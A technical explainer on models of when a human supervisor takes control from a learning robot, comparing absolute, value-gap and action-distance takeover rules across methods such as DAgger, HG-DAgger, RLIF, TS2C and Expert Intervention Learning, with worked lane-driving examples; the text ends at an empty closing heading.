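# Value-gap threshold models of when a human supervisor takes over from a learning robot

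## How a robot learns from a supervisor who can take over

A value-gap threshold model predicts when a person supervising a learning robot will take control. It assumes that the person compares the robot's action with the one they would have taken, and steps in only if the robot's action is worth less by more than some margin. In a simpler variant, the person judges every action against a fixed standard instead. Researchers use both kinds of model to get more training signal from recordings of supervised robots, and to simulate supervisors so that they can test new algorithms without recruiting people.

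The setting resembles a driving lesson in which a car steers itself, badly at first, while a person keeps their hands near the wheel and grabs it when the car starts to leave the road. The person is the supervisor, the car is the learner, and grabbing the wheel is a takeover, which most papers call an intervention. Once the car is back on course, the supervisor lets go and the learner drives until its next mistake. A recording of the session includes the stretches when the supervisor drove and the non-intervened steps, when the learner drove and the supervisor let it continue.

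### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the robot is in a state $s$, a description of the situation complete enough to predict what can happen next, and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, possibly with some randomness, and returns a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that encodes the purpose of the task. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and both people and robots have policies. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

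The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards from state $s$ onwards when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total when the first action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and $\pi$ chooses from the next step on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Suppose a car is always in one of three places: the centre of its lane, the edge, or the ditch. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the centre and 0 for any other. Holding course keeps the car where it is, steering in moves it from the edge to the centre, and steering out moves it one place nearer the ditch, which it can never leave. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. A competent driver holds course in the centre and steers in at the edge. Starting from the centre, this driver collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from the edge, the driver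 earns nothing for one step and is then in the centre, so the edge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The formula then gives the action values under this driver's policy.

| Where the car is | Hold course | Steer in | Steer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 | – | 9.1 |
| Edge | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |

Drifting out of the centre loses only 0.9 in value, because the competent driver corrects it at the next step. Steering out at the edge loses 9, because no driver can correct it. If the values are instead computed for a driver who holds course everywhere, holding at the edge is worth 0 rather than 8.1, since the car stays there for good. Steering in is still worth 9, so holding goes from 0.9 worse than steering in to 9 worse. Because an action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards, an explanation of takeovers based on action values has to specify whose policy it assumes.

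### Copying an expert, and why the errors compound

The simplest way to train a robot from a person is behavioural cloning. The expert performs the task, and an algorithm uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. The policy can fail in states the expert rarely visits. An expert driver, for example, stays in the centre of the lane, so the data contain hardly any cases of a car at the edge. If the learner slips and ends up at the edge, it has few examples to follow and is likely to slip again. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches is called covariate shift. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that because of it, a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself.

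Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the extra cost that a learner can incur when it imitates an expert imperfectly. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and the task lasts $T$ steps that each cost between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error probability of 0.001 and 100 steps, that comes to 10, whereas errors that did not compound would add 0.1. The bound is tight because a cloned policy does this badly on some tasks.

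Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions for the states that the learner itself reaches. In the first round, the expert drives, and the algorithm trains a policy on the resulting data. The policy then drives, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best in validation. Optionally, the vehicle executes the expert's action with probability $\beta$ at each step and the policy's action otherwise, with $\beta$ shrinking from round to round.

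The analysis of DAgger already contains a value gap. Ross and colleagues consider a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in its own states, and replace the expert by that policy one step at a time. A replacement makes a difference only where the two choose differently, and there it raises the expected cost by at most

$$u = \max_{s,a}\,\left[\,Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s))\,\right]$$

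where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $Q$ counts costs, so that higher is worse. Over the whole task the excess is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can recover from any slip within a few steps, as from a drift out of the centre, $u$ is a small constant and the excess grows only in proportion to $T$. If a slip can put the car in the ditch, $u$ may itself grow with $T$, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The gap serves here to bound what mistakes cost. Nobody in the analysis watches the gap or reacts to it.

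The linear bound also holds for DAgger after enough rounds, if some available policy can imitate the expert well across all the states collected. DAgger also needs an expert to label every one of those states. In one experiment, on a racing game, the expert was a person. In another, on Super Mario Bros., it was a near-optimal planner, a program that can label states indefinitely.

People find this labelling awkward. When the learner has full control, the person's steering has no effect on the car, so they cannot feel whether a correction was too weak or too strong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, attribute delayed responses and the resulting over-corrections in the labels to this lack of feedback. They add that much of the labelling is wasted on states that a competent learner would never enter. When the coin toss gives the person some control,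 control switches rapidly between two drivers, and the person feels this as lag in the steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare this with the oscillations that pilots cause when they over-correct an aircraft, and note that switching between two controllers can destabilise a vehicle that either could steer safely alone. A larger $\beta$ gives the person more control, but at $\beta = 1$ the method is behavioural cloning again.

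### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues developed human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), which keeps DAgger's cycle of driving and retraining but lets the person decide who is in control.

1. The expert drives, and the algorithm trains a first policy on these demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. The learner drives while the expert watches.
3. When the expert sees that the learner has entered an unsafe region, they take control, bring the car back to a safe region without interruption, and then return control. In the test car, turning the wheel took control and pressing a button gave it back.
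4. The algorithm stores only the steps at which the expert was in control, each as a pair: what the learner's sensors registered, and what the expert did.
5. After a set number of such drives the algorithm trains a new policy on everything stored so far, and the learner drives again.

The training data never includes the learner's own steps, good or bad. If a car holds the centre of the lane for ten minutes before one takeover, only the few seconds of the supervisor's rescue are added to the data.

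The criterion by which the expert decides gets a single definition. Kelly and colleagues posit a permitted set $\mathcal{P}$ of states that are safe "as judged by the human expert", and write the takeover as a gate that opens whenever the current state $x_t$ lies outside it:

$$g(x_t) = 1 \text{ if } x_t \notin \mathcal{P}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

They do not specify how the expert draws the border of $\mathcal{P}$. The formula does not include the learner's action or any reward or value. At the edge of the lane, the gate therefore opens if the edge lies outside the permitted set and stays shut if it lies inside, whether the learner is steering back into the lane or toward the ditch. A real supervisor would presumably treat those two cases differently. Later descriptions of the algorithm have loosened the criterion accordingly. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, experts step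 in "when the policy struggles", which is a judgement about the learner's conduct rather than the car's position.

HG-DAgger learns a threshold on the learner's doubt, not on a difference in value, though readers who know value-based models can easily confuse the two. The learner consists of several neural networks trained side by side, each of which outputs an action. These actions vary more where training data are sparse. Kelly and colleagues define doubt as the length of the vector of variances, one for each component of the action. The algorithm logs the doubt at every takeover. After training, it sets the threshold $\tau$ to the mean of the last quarter of the log, on the reasoning that late takeovers involve policies close to the final one.

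The threshold is used after training to mark the states in which the finished policy can be trusted, and it does not decide who drives during training. It worked well in simulation, where cars that started in states with doubt below $\tau$ collided about 0.6 times per kilometre, against 7.5 times for cars that started above it. Doubt measures how familiar a situation is, which differs from action value because a familiar situation can be dangerous and an unfamiliar one harmless. A later interpretation of HG-DAgger's third step is that the supervisor takes over when the value of the robot's action falls too low, or too far below the value of the supervisor's own action.

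HG-DAgger did well as a training method when Kelly and colleagues compared it with behavioural cloning and DAgger. The learner had to weave between stationary cars, about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane road. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert actions, and received roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was driving more of the time. In a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider the road test too small to settle much. They also exclude tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly, a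 condition that matters for any theory that draws conclusions from the exact moment of a takeover.

HG-DAgger cautiously discards the learner's own steps. Spencer and colleagues observe that these steps are hard to use because nobody knows explicitly what criterion the person uses to intervene. But they also construct an example in which HG-DAgger fails because it lacks the information in those steps.

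### Who decides, the person or the robot

HG-DAgger is human-gated, meaning that the person decides when control changes hands and so must watch all the time. In a robot-gated method, the robot asks for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot-gated method designed for people who oversee several robots at once. The robot requests a takeover when a state is unfamiliar or when its estimated chance of completing the task from there is low. The user chooses the share of steps at which requests may occur, and the algorithm sets the thresholds for unfamiliarity and chance of success to match. The estimated chance of success is an action value under the robot's own policy, so the method uses a value threshold that the robot computes and applies to itself. The human's criterion can still matter in a robot-gated method. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning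 with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an algorithm that trains a stand-in for an action-value function to reproduce the moments at which a human would have stepped in, although its tests involved no real people.

### Takeovers in current robot training

Human-gated takeovers have since been used to train robot arms. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues let an operator take over the arm with a hand-held 3D mouse while it learned tasks such as inserting memory cards or fitting a timing belt. Their system, HIL-SERL, also learns from the robot's own steps, which HG-DAgger discards. It stores those steps as experience, and stores the operator's steps as both experience and demonstrations. Training draws equally on the two stores and rewards success at the task, so the robot can outperform its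 operator. Success averaged 100%, against 49.7% for policies that imitated people. Those policies were trained with HG-DAgger on most tasks, using the same number of runs and a comparable number of takeovers, and with plain cloning on two tasks where takeovers were impractical.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applies the same form of takeover to a much larger model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and use its predictions to label each of the robot's own actions as better or worse than a set standard. They always label human corrections as better, whatever the network predicts. They justify this by assuming that experts correct well, but they also call intervening "a disruptive event" and concede that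 even experts cannot keep the quality of their interventions constant. The full method learns from unassisted attempts as well as corrections. It more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. HG-DAgger is still used as a baseline, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with it on five tasks with a real robot arm.

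All these systems record what the supervisor did after taking control. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) separates those actions from the decision to take control. It describes the supervisor as a policy $\pi_h$, which chooses the corrective actions, and a gate $g$, which gives the probability of a takeover given the last few states and actions. Each takeover provides a series of examples of $\pi_h$. The data it provides about $g$ show only that the supervisor let the robot continue for a series of steps and then took over, but not why.

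A recording of a takeover can fit several explanations of why the supervisor stepped in. Suppose that the learner drifts from the centre to the edge and holds course there for two steps, and the supervisor takes the wheel on the third. The supervisor may regard the edge as out of bounds and have been slow to react. They may have judged that holding course was now too much worse than steering in, or have waited to see whether the car would recover by itself. They may also have been following a training plan. Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections, to leave the robot to explore otherwise, and to avoid frequent long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the robot's value estimates. Each explanation implies a different assessment of the two steps that the supervisor let pass. To learn anything from those steps, an algorithm needs an assumption about why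 the supervisor took over when they did.

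## Three takeover rules: low value, value gap, different action

Researchers have used three main forms of that assumption. Let $a$ be the action the learner takes in state $s$, and $a_h$ the action the supervisor would have taken there.

- Absolute rule: the supervisor takes over when the learner's action is worth less than a fixed standard, the absolute threshold $B$. In symbols, $Q(s,a) < B$.
- Gap rule: the supervisor takes over when the learner's action is worth less than their own by more than a margin $\delta$, so that $Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a) > \delta$.
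- Distance rule: the supervisor takes over when the two actions are further apart than a set limit $d$, so that $\lVert a - a_h \rVert > d$, whatever either action is worth.

Authors do not always distinguish these rules, perhaps because a serious mistake tends to trigger all three. Milder mistakes can trigger some of the rules and not others.

### Four states that tell the rules apart

Suppose action values run from 0 to 100, with $B = 50$ and $\delta = 10$, and the distance rule allows the two steering angles to differ by up to 20 degrees.

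| Situation | Supervisor's action is worth | Learner's action is worth | Steering differs by | Rules that trigger a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 90 | 75 | 5° | Gap |
| Skid already under way | 30 | 28 | 5° | Absolute |
| Obstacle, clear on both sides | 80 | 80 | 60° | Distance |
| Just before a cliff | 80 | 20 | 45° | All three |

On the open road, the learner steers slightly wide and runs along the rough verge. It loses time but is in no danger, so its action easily meets the fixed standard. A supervisor who follows the gap rule takes over anyway, because they could do 15 points better.

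In the skid, both drivers would steer almost the same way, and neither has much chance of saving the car. The gap rule leaves the learner in control at a very dangerous moment, because taking over would gain only 2 points. The absolute rule gives the supervisor control, although their action is also worth less than 50.

If the supervisor would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner passes it on the right, which is just as good, only the distance rule leads to a takeover. Under that rule, the supervisor wants the learner to copy them, while both value rules allow any action that is as good as the supervisor's.

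The gap rule is equivalent to an absolute rule whose threshold, $Q(s,a_h) - \delta$, changes with the situation. The threshold is 80 on the open road and 20 in the skid. The two rules coincide only where the supervisor's own action is worth 60. The gap rule is stricter than the absolute rule in better situations and more lenient in worse ones. It is therefore impossible to tell which rule the supervisor followed from a recording that contains only emergencies like the cliff.

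### Who assumes which rule

In Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), Spencer and colleagues assume an absolute rule. The supervisor tolerates a fixed set of state-action pairs, the good-enough region $G$, and takes over as soon as the learner leaves it. Inside $G$ the learner stays in control even when the supervisor would have acted differently, which excludes the distance rule. The supervisor they programmed for their simulations assigns a cost to the learner's current action, takes over when the cost exceeds a fixed limit, and drives until it drops back below that limit.

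Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, assume a gap rule with some randomness. RLIF is an algorithm that trains a learner to avoid takeovers, and its simulated supervisor takes over with probability

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } \Delta(s) > \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{if } \Delta(s) \le \delta \end{cases}$$

The value gap is $\Delta(s) = Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_h) - Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$, where $Q^{\text{ref}}$ gives action values under a reference policy, which need not be the supervisor's own. A supervisor with a small $\delta$ steps in over slight faults.

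In practice, Luo and colleagues set $\beta$ to a value such as 0.95. The supervisor then fails to take over at one in twenty of the steps where the gap exceeds the margin, and takes over at one in twenty of the steps where it does not. Over 200 steps within the margin, the supervisor takes over about 10 times for reasons unrelated to what the learner did. Even a flawless learner has only about a 1 in 29,000 chance of completing all 200 steps without a takeover.

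The randomness is also crude. With a margin of 10, gaps of 11 and 60 both give a 95% chance of a takeover. The single parameter $\beta$ sets the rates of both missed and needless takeovers, so no value of it fits a person who misses many faults but almost never interrupts without cause. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead has the probability rise smoothly with the gap, after subtracting a penalty for the effort of taking over.

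For the experiments, Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed margin with a ratio, which they found effective. The condition became $0.97 \times Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_h) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$, so the learner's action counts as a fault if it is worth over 3% less than the supervisor's. Of the four states, the open road now allows a gap of 2.7 and the skid only 0.9. This makes a takeover likely in the skid, which the fixed margin of 10 did not. The ratio makes sense only for positive values. If the learner does exactly what the supervisor would have done and that action is worth −30, the condition still holds, because 0.97 × −30 is −29.1, which is greater than −30.

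For the DAgger and HG-DAgger baselines in the same experiments, the simulated supervisor followed a distance rule or took over at random. Luo and colleagues attribute the distance rule to Kelly and colleagues and to Ross and colleagues. But in Kelly and colleagues' definition of HG-DAgger, takeover depends only on whether the car's state is in the permitted set, and DAgger chooses who drives at random. Spencer and colleagues describe HG-DAgger as having the same rule as EIL. Anyone reading HG-DAgger results therefore needs to check which takeover rule was used.

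The notation is also confusing because Spencer and colleagues use $B$ for a fixed limit, while Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, use it for the margin in a gap rule. Most of their simulated supervisors follow this rule, without randomness. They also test supervisors that react to the state alone. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, one of these intervenes when the craft descends too fast near the ground. This is more like HG-DAgger's permitted set than any rule about values.

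### Whose values do the judging

The absolute and gap rules both require a reference value function, which the supervisor uses to judge actions. Researchers have used the value function of the supervisor's own policy, an optimal policy, or a separate reference policy.

Under the supervisor's own policy, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of letting the learner take one action before the supervisor takes over from the next step on. This value seems a natural basis for deciding whether to wait a moment longer, but a supervisor who decides this way at every step can end up tolerating a learner that never recovers.

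For example, when the car is at the edge of its lane, holding course is worth only 0.9 less than steering in, given a discount factor of 0.9 and a competent driver's values. A supervisor with a margin of 1 therefore lets the car hold course. At the next step the car is still at the edge and the gap is still 0.9, so the supervisor waits again. The car stays there forever and earns nothing, whereas the supervisor would have earned 9 by steering in. The loss equals the discounted sum of the gaps that the supervisor let pass: 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the supervisor instead uses the values of a driver who always holds course, the gap is 9 from the start and they take over immediately.

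Using optimal values does not remove this problem, because the competent driver in the example is already optimal. Pronovost and colleagues use optimal values in their gap rule, and their simulated supervisor also acts optimally. The gap then measures the value lost through one mistake, assuming no more mistakes follow. That assumption is wrong for a learner that repeats its mistakes.

RLIF treats a supervisor's ability to judge the robot separately from their ability to control it. Luo and colleagues reason that a mistake is often easier to detect than to correct well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has recognised the danger, but their braking is a poor example of how to drive. Someone may also see that a robot is failing at a task they could not perform themselves. The reference policy in the formula can therefore be much better than the supervisor's own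 policy.

The formula captures this idea only in part, because it compares the learner's action with the supervisor's and not with the best one available. Suppose the reference values are 85 for the best action, 28 for the learner's and 30 for the supervisor's. The supervisor can tell that the learner has blundered, but the gap is only 2, so with a margin of 10 the chance of a takeover is 5%. An absolute rule with $B = 50$ would trigger a takeover.

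Luo and colleagues prove their theoretical guarantee under a different condition. A takeover is likely if the learner's action is worse than the reference policy's choice by more than $\delta$ under the reference values, or worse than the supervisor's choice by more than $\delta$ under the supervisor's values. In the example, if the reference policy chooses the best action, its choice is worth 57 more than the learner's, and the supervisor probably takes over. The guarantee therefore assumes supervisors who behave differently from those in the experiments.

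The quality of the reference policy also matters in practice. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot under a weak supervisor. On a scale where a good policy scores 100, the learner averaged 103 when the reference values came from a strong policy and 34 when they came from a poor one.

A programmer can choose any of these value functions for a simulated supervisor, but nobody can look up the one a person uses. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert has no precise internal score or limit, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fully represent human behaviour.

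### A teacher that follows the gap rule by construction

If the supervisor is itself a trained policy, its reference value function is known. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, built a teacher of this kind. It does not stand in for a person, and its takeovers are a permanent part of the training method, which they call Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C). The teacher, with policy $\pi_t$, takes over from a learner with policy $\pi$ when

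$$V^{\pi_t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\,] > \varepsilon$$

This is a gap rule with margin $\varepsilon$ that uses the teacher's own values. The second term is the average value of the actions the learner might choose in the state, weighted by how likely the learner is to choose each one, so the teacher responds to the learner's tendencies rather than to a single action. If the learner is equally likely to pick an action worth 80 or one worth 60, the term equals 70.

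The teacher first drives for 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions, while ten neural networks learn to estimate its action values from the rewards. After that, the teacher and the learner both propose an action at every step. The teacher takes over if the networks' average estimate of the value gap exceeds 1.2, or if the variance of their estimates for the learner's action exceeds 2.5. The second test detects unfamiliar situations, much like the measure of doubt in HG-DAgger, so even this teacher takes over at some steps where the estimated gap is small.

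Xue and colleagues chose a value rule so that the learner could overtake a slow vehicle even when the teacher would follow it. A teacher that reacts to any difference in action takes over every time, and the car never gets past. Under the gap rule, the learner may overtake as long as the teacher's value for overtaking is not much lower than its value for following. Overtaking need not have the higher value, which matters because the teacher's values are calculated as if the teacher will be driving again at the next step. The leniency that leaves a car stuck at the edge of its lane is useful here, since it lets the learner complete a manoeuvre that the teacher would never attempt.

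Xue and colleagues also bound the reward lost through that leniency. With exact values, the total discounted reward that the teacher and learner earn together is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below what the teacher would earn alone. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 120. This guarantee is loose, because the reward for reaching the destination in their driving simulator is 20. The corresponding bound for a rule based on differences in action grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at this discount factor, while $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. That bound also limits how far the pair can outperform the teacher.

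The experiments support the gap rule more clearly than the bounds do. Xue and colleagues trained learners in the simulator under strong, medium and weak teachers, with four random seeds for each algorithm. TS2C's learners did well under all three teachers. EGPO, whose teacher overrides actions it would be unlikely to choose itself, did much worse under the medium and weak ones. TS2C's takeover rate dropped quickly once the learner began to drive, while EGPO's stayed high. TS2C did poorly when Xue and colleagues replaced only its gap rule with one based on action differences, which suggests that the gap rule accounts for much of the advantage.

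EGPO did best in one environment, a pendulum that the learner controls with a single number. Xue and colleagues explain that the best action there is never far from the teacher's, so requiring the learner to act like the teacher does little harm.

EGPO's rule is a variant of the distance rule that measures distance by probability, so it depends on how varied the teacher's behaviour is. A teacher that passes obstacles on the left half the time and on the right half the time would accept either from a learner. One that always passes on the left would reject the right-hand route, even if it is just as good. When Xue and colleagues gave EGPO a teacher whose actions varied less, the teacher took over much more often and the learner performed very badly.

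They also compared TS2C with Importance Advising, an older method in which the teacher takes over when its best and worst actions in a state differ widely in value. This rule depends on values but ignores what the learner is doing, so near the cliff the teacher would take control even from a learner that was already braking.

### What a margin is measured in

In the four-state example, a margin of 10 is meaningful only because the values run from 0 to 100. If a programmer multiplies every reward by 10, the same policies remain the best, but every value gap becomes ten times as large, so a margin of 10 now triggers takeovers at what used to be a gap of 1.

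Changes to the rewards affect the rules differently. If the programmer adds a constant to every reward in a task that never ends, all action values shift by the same amount. The gaps do not change, but a fixed $B$ now represents a different standard. RLIF's ratio changes when a constant is added, but multiplying every reward by a positive number changes only the gaps and not the ratio. The distance rule does not depend on rewards, but its limit depends on the units of the actions and on how much a difference in steering counts relative to a difference in braking.

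The discount factor is harder to correct for, because changing it does not scale all value gaps equally. In the lane example with $\gamma = 0.9$, holding course at the edge has a value gap of 0.9 and steering into the ditch has a gap of 9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the gaps are 0.99 and 99. Holding course delays the return to the centre by one step, whatever the discount factor. Steering into the ditch loses all later reward, which counts for more at a higher discount factor. A supervisor with a margin of 10 therefore never takes over at $\gamma = 0.9$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ they take over when the robot steers into the ditch, though still not when it holds course.

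Published margins therefore cannot be compared directly. In Lunar Lander, where an episode succeeds if its total reward reaches 200, Pronovost and colleagues used margins of 5, 3 and 1 to represent supervisors whose takeovers carry little, moderate and much information. TS2C used a margin of 1.2 in a different task with different rewards, so its margin being smaller than 5 does not mean its supervisor is more demanding.

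Xue and colleagues set their thresholds so that the teacher would drive for less than 5% of the steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned the cost of taking over in their simulations to keep the share of takeovers below 30%. Both teams chose these values to limit takeovers rather than to match a measurement of how much loss a person will accept. A margin chosen this way also depends on the learner's skill. A skilled learner makes fewer large mistakes, so the supervisor needs a smaller margin to take over from it as often as from a clumsy one.

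## Expert Intervention Learning: "good enough" as a bound on a score

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) does not require choosing a margin in units of reward, because its learner never receives a reward. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). A year later, Spencer and colleagues published a longer account with fuller proofs, a counter-example to HG-DAgger and another experiment.

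Many tasks, such as driving, have several acceptable solutions, and the user often does not care which one the robot finds. If the robot only has to be good enough, it needs to learn the limits of what the supervisor tolerates, rather than the expert's best action in every situation. Both takeovers and the periods without them provide evidence about where those limits lie.

### Three assumptions about the supervisor

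EIL's absolute rule amounts to three assumptions:

1. The supervisor considers a region $G$ of state-action pairs good enough.
2. While the learner is in $G$, the supervisor does not take over, even if they would have acted differently.
3. As soon as the learner leaves $G$, the supervisor takes over and drives until the system is back in $G$.

Under Assumption 3, the supervisor takes over whenever a step is outside $G$, so a step without an intervention is a sign of approval. A takeover is a sign of a fault because, under Assumption 2, the supervisor waits while the learner is still inside $G$.

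Both inferences depend on the supervisor being exact. The supervisor must take over "as soon as" the learner leaves the region, without time to react or to see whether the car recovers. The region is also fixed, so the model excludes a supervisor who grows stricter as the learner improves or who comes to trust it. Teegavarapu and colleagues found in human data that takeovers tend to follow a period of stalled progress, which a rule about single state-action pairs cannot express.

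Given these assumptions, Spencer and colleagues look for a policy that spends little time outside $G$ and also copies what the supervisor did after taking over:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{(s,\pi(s))\notin G\}\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^I_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s)\neq\pi_E(s)\}\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_E$ is the supervisor's policy. The distribution $d_\pi$ covers the states that the learner reaches while it is in control, and $d^I_\pi$ covers the states that the supervisor passes through after a takeover. In the analysis, a takeover ends the learner's episode, which keeps the two distributions separate. The parameter $\lambda$ is the weight on the imitation term. A learner that never leaves $G$ does not need to recover, but Spencer and colleagues include the imitation term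 because the supervisor's actions speed up learning.

### Sorting an episode

The learner cannot observe $G$, so EIL estimates it from the timing of takeovers. Suppose the learner drives for 60 steps, drifting toward a wall near the end, and the supervisor then takes over for 10 steps. EIL marks the last fraction $\alpha_L$ of the learner's steps as bad. It also marks the first fraction $\alpha_E$ of the supervisor's steps as bad, because the car may still be in trouble.

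With $\alpha_L = 0.25$ and $\alpha_E = 0.2$, the example gives the following labels.

| Steps | Who drives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | Learner | Good enough |
| 46–60 | Learner | Bad |
| 61–62 | Supervisor | Bad, and intervention |
| 63–70 | Supervisor | Intervention |

Steps 61 and 62 have two labels, and both can be correct. Just after the takeover, the car may be in a position where no action is acceptable, but the supervisor's action can still be the best one available.

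Marking more than one of the learner's steps as bad is in tension with assumption 3. If the supervisor took over as soon as the learner left $G$, only the final step would be outside it. Spencer and colleagues justify marking more steps by the way their robot car chooses its actions. At every step, the car picks a path 15 steps long, or about 3 metres, follows the first part of it, and plans again. By the time the car reaches a bad state, it has usually been planning to go there for 15 steps. They therefore set $\alpha_L$ so that the last 15 learner steps before a takeover count as bad. They considered the supervisor's reaction time less important because it was usually much shorter than 15 steps. They found that $\alpha_E = 0$ worked well for a skilled supervisor, who returns to $G$ quickly.

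Both values depend on the robot and the person, and the experimenter sets them by hand. Spencer and colleagues expect a poor choice to reduce EIL's performance gradually, at worst to that of HG-DAgger. A later test with slow supervisors did not support this expectation.

### Three constraints on a score

EIL's learner has a score function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and always takes the action with the lowest score. The score is a cost, but it need not satisfy the Bellman equation, under which an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A score of 3 is therefore not an estimate of future cost. It matters only in comparison with the scores of other actions in the same state and with a threshold $B$.

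Each label places a constraint on the score. The number of violated constraints is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so EIL minimises hinge losses instead. Each hinge loss is zero when its constraint holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the size of the violation.

| Label | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | $Q_\theta(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\; Q_\theta(s,a) - B)$ |
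| Bad | $Q_\theta(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\; B - Q_\theta(s,a))$ |
| Intervention | $Q_\theta(s,a) < Q_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\; Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a'))$ |

With $B = 0$, a good-enough pair that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.4, and one that scores −2 has none. Suppose the supervisor steers in at the edge of a lane, and the learner's scores are 1.0 for steering in, 0.5 for holding course and 1.2 for steering out. The intervention loss is 0.5 because holding course scores 0.5 lower than steering in, when it should score higher. Steering out adds nothing because it already scores higher.

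The bounds loss $\ell_B$ combines the losses for good-enough and bad pairs, and is derived from the timing of takeovers. The intervention loss $\ell_C$ is derived from the supervisor's actions. EIL minimises $\ell_B + \lambda\ell_C$. If $\lambda$ is very large, the bounds loss has little effect and the method is effectively HG-DAgger. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the learner learns which of its steps were acceptable but makes little use of what the supervisor did instead. Spencer and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$.

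Training follows DAgger's cycle of driving, adding to the data and retraining. In each round, the algorithm labels the new steps, including any takeover steps, then finds the parameters that minimise the total loss on all the data so far.

Korkmaz and Bıyık group EIL with methods that use non-intervened steps without modelling why the supervisor let them pass. EIL does assume the supervisor let a step pass because it was good enough. But it doesn't model the probability of a takeover, so it can't represent a supervisor who usually notices faults but occasionally misses one. When the supervisor misses a fault, EIL records a bad step as a good one.

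### Why the learner's threshold can be zero

Spencer and colleagues set $B = 0$ and call its precise value irrelevant. Changing $B$ only shifts the learner's scores by a constant. Suppose that, with $B = 0$, a learner scores holding course at −2 and steering out at 3. If $B$ moves to 5 and the learner adds 5 to every score, holding course is still acceptable, steering out is still bad, and the order of the actions and every loss stay the same. This works only if the score function has an adjustable constant, as theirs did.

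The supervisor's own threshold, $B_E$, sets the size of $G$. The learner never observes $B_E$, but it determines when takeovers happen and therefore which steps the algorithm labels as good or bad. Suppose a car drifts slowly from the centre of its lane to the edge. A strict supervisor takes over early, so the algorithm marks steps near the centre as bad. If a lax supervisor waits until the car reaches the edge, the algorithm marks those same steps as good enough. Two learners, one trained on each supervisor's recordings, would learn different borders even though both use $B = 0$.

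A score of zero thus means behavior that a particular supervisor found just tolerable. Pooling recordings from several people is risky because one person's takeovers can mark as bad the same steps that another person let pass. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that learning from multiple supervisors needs more care and leave the problem to later work.

### What the guarantee covers

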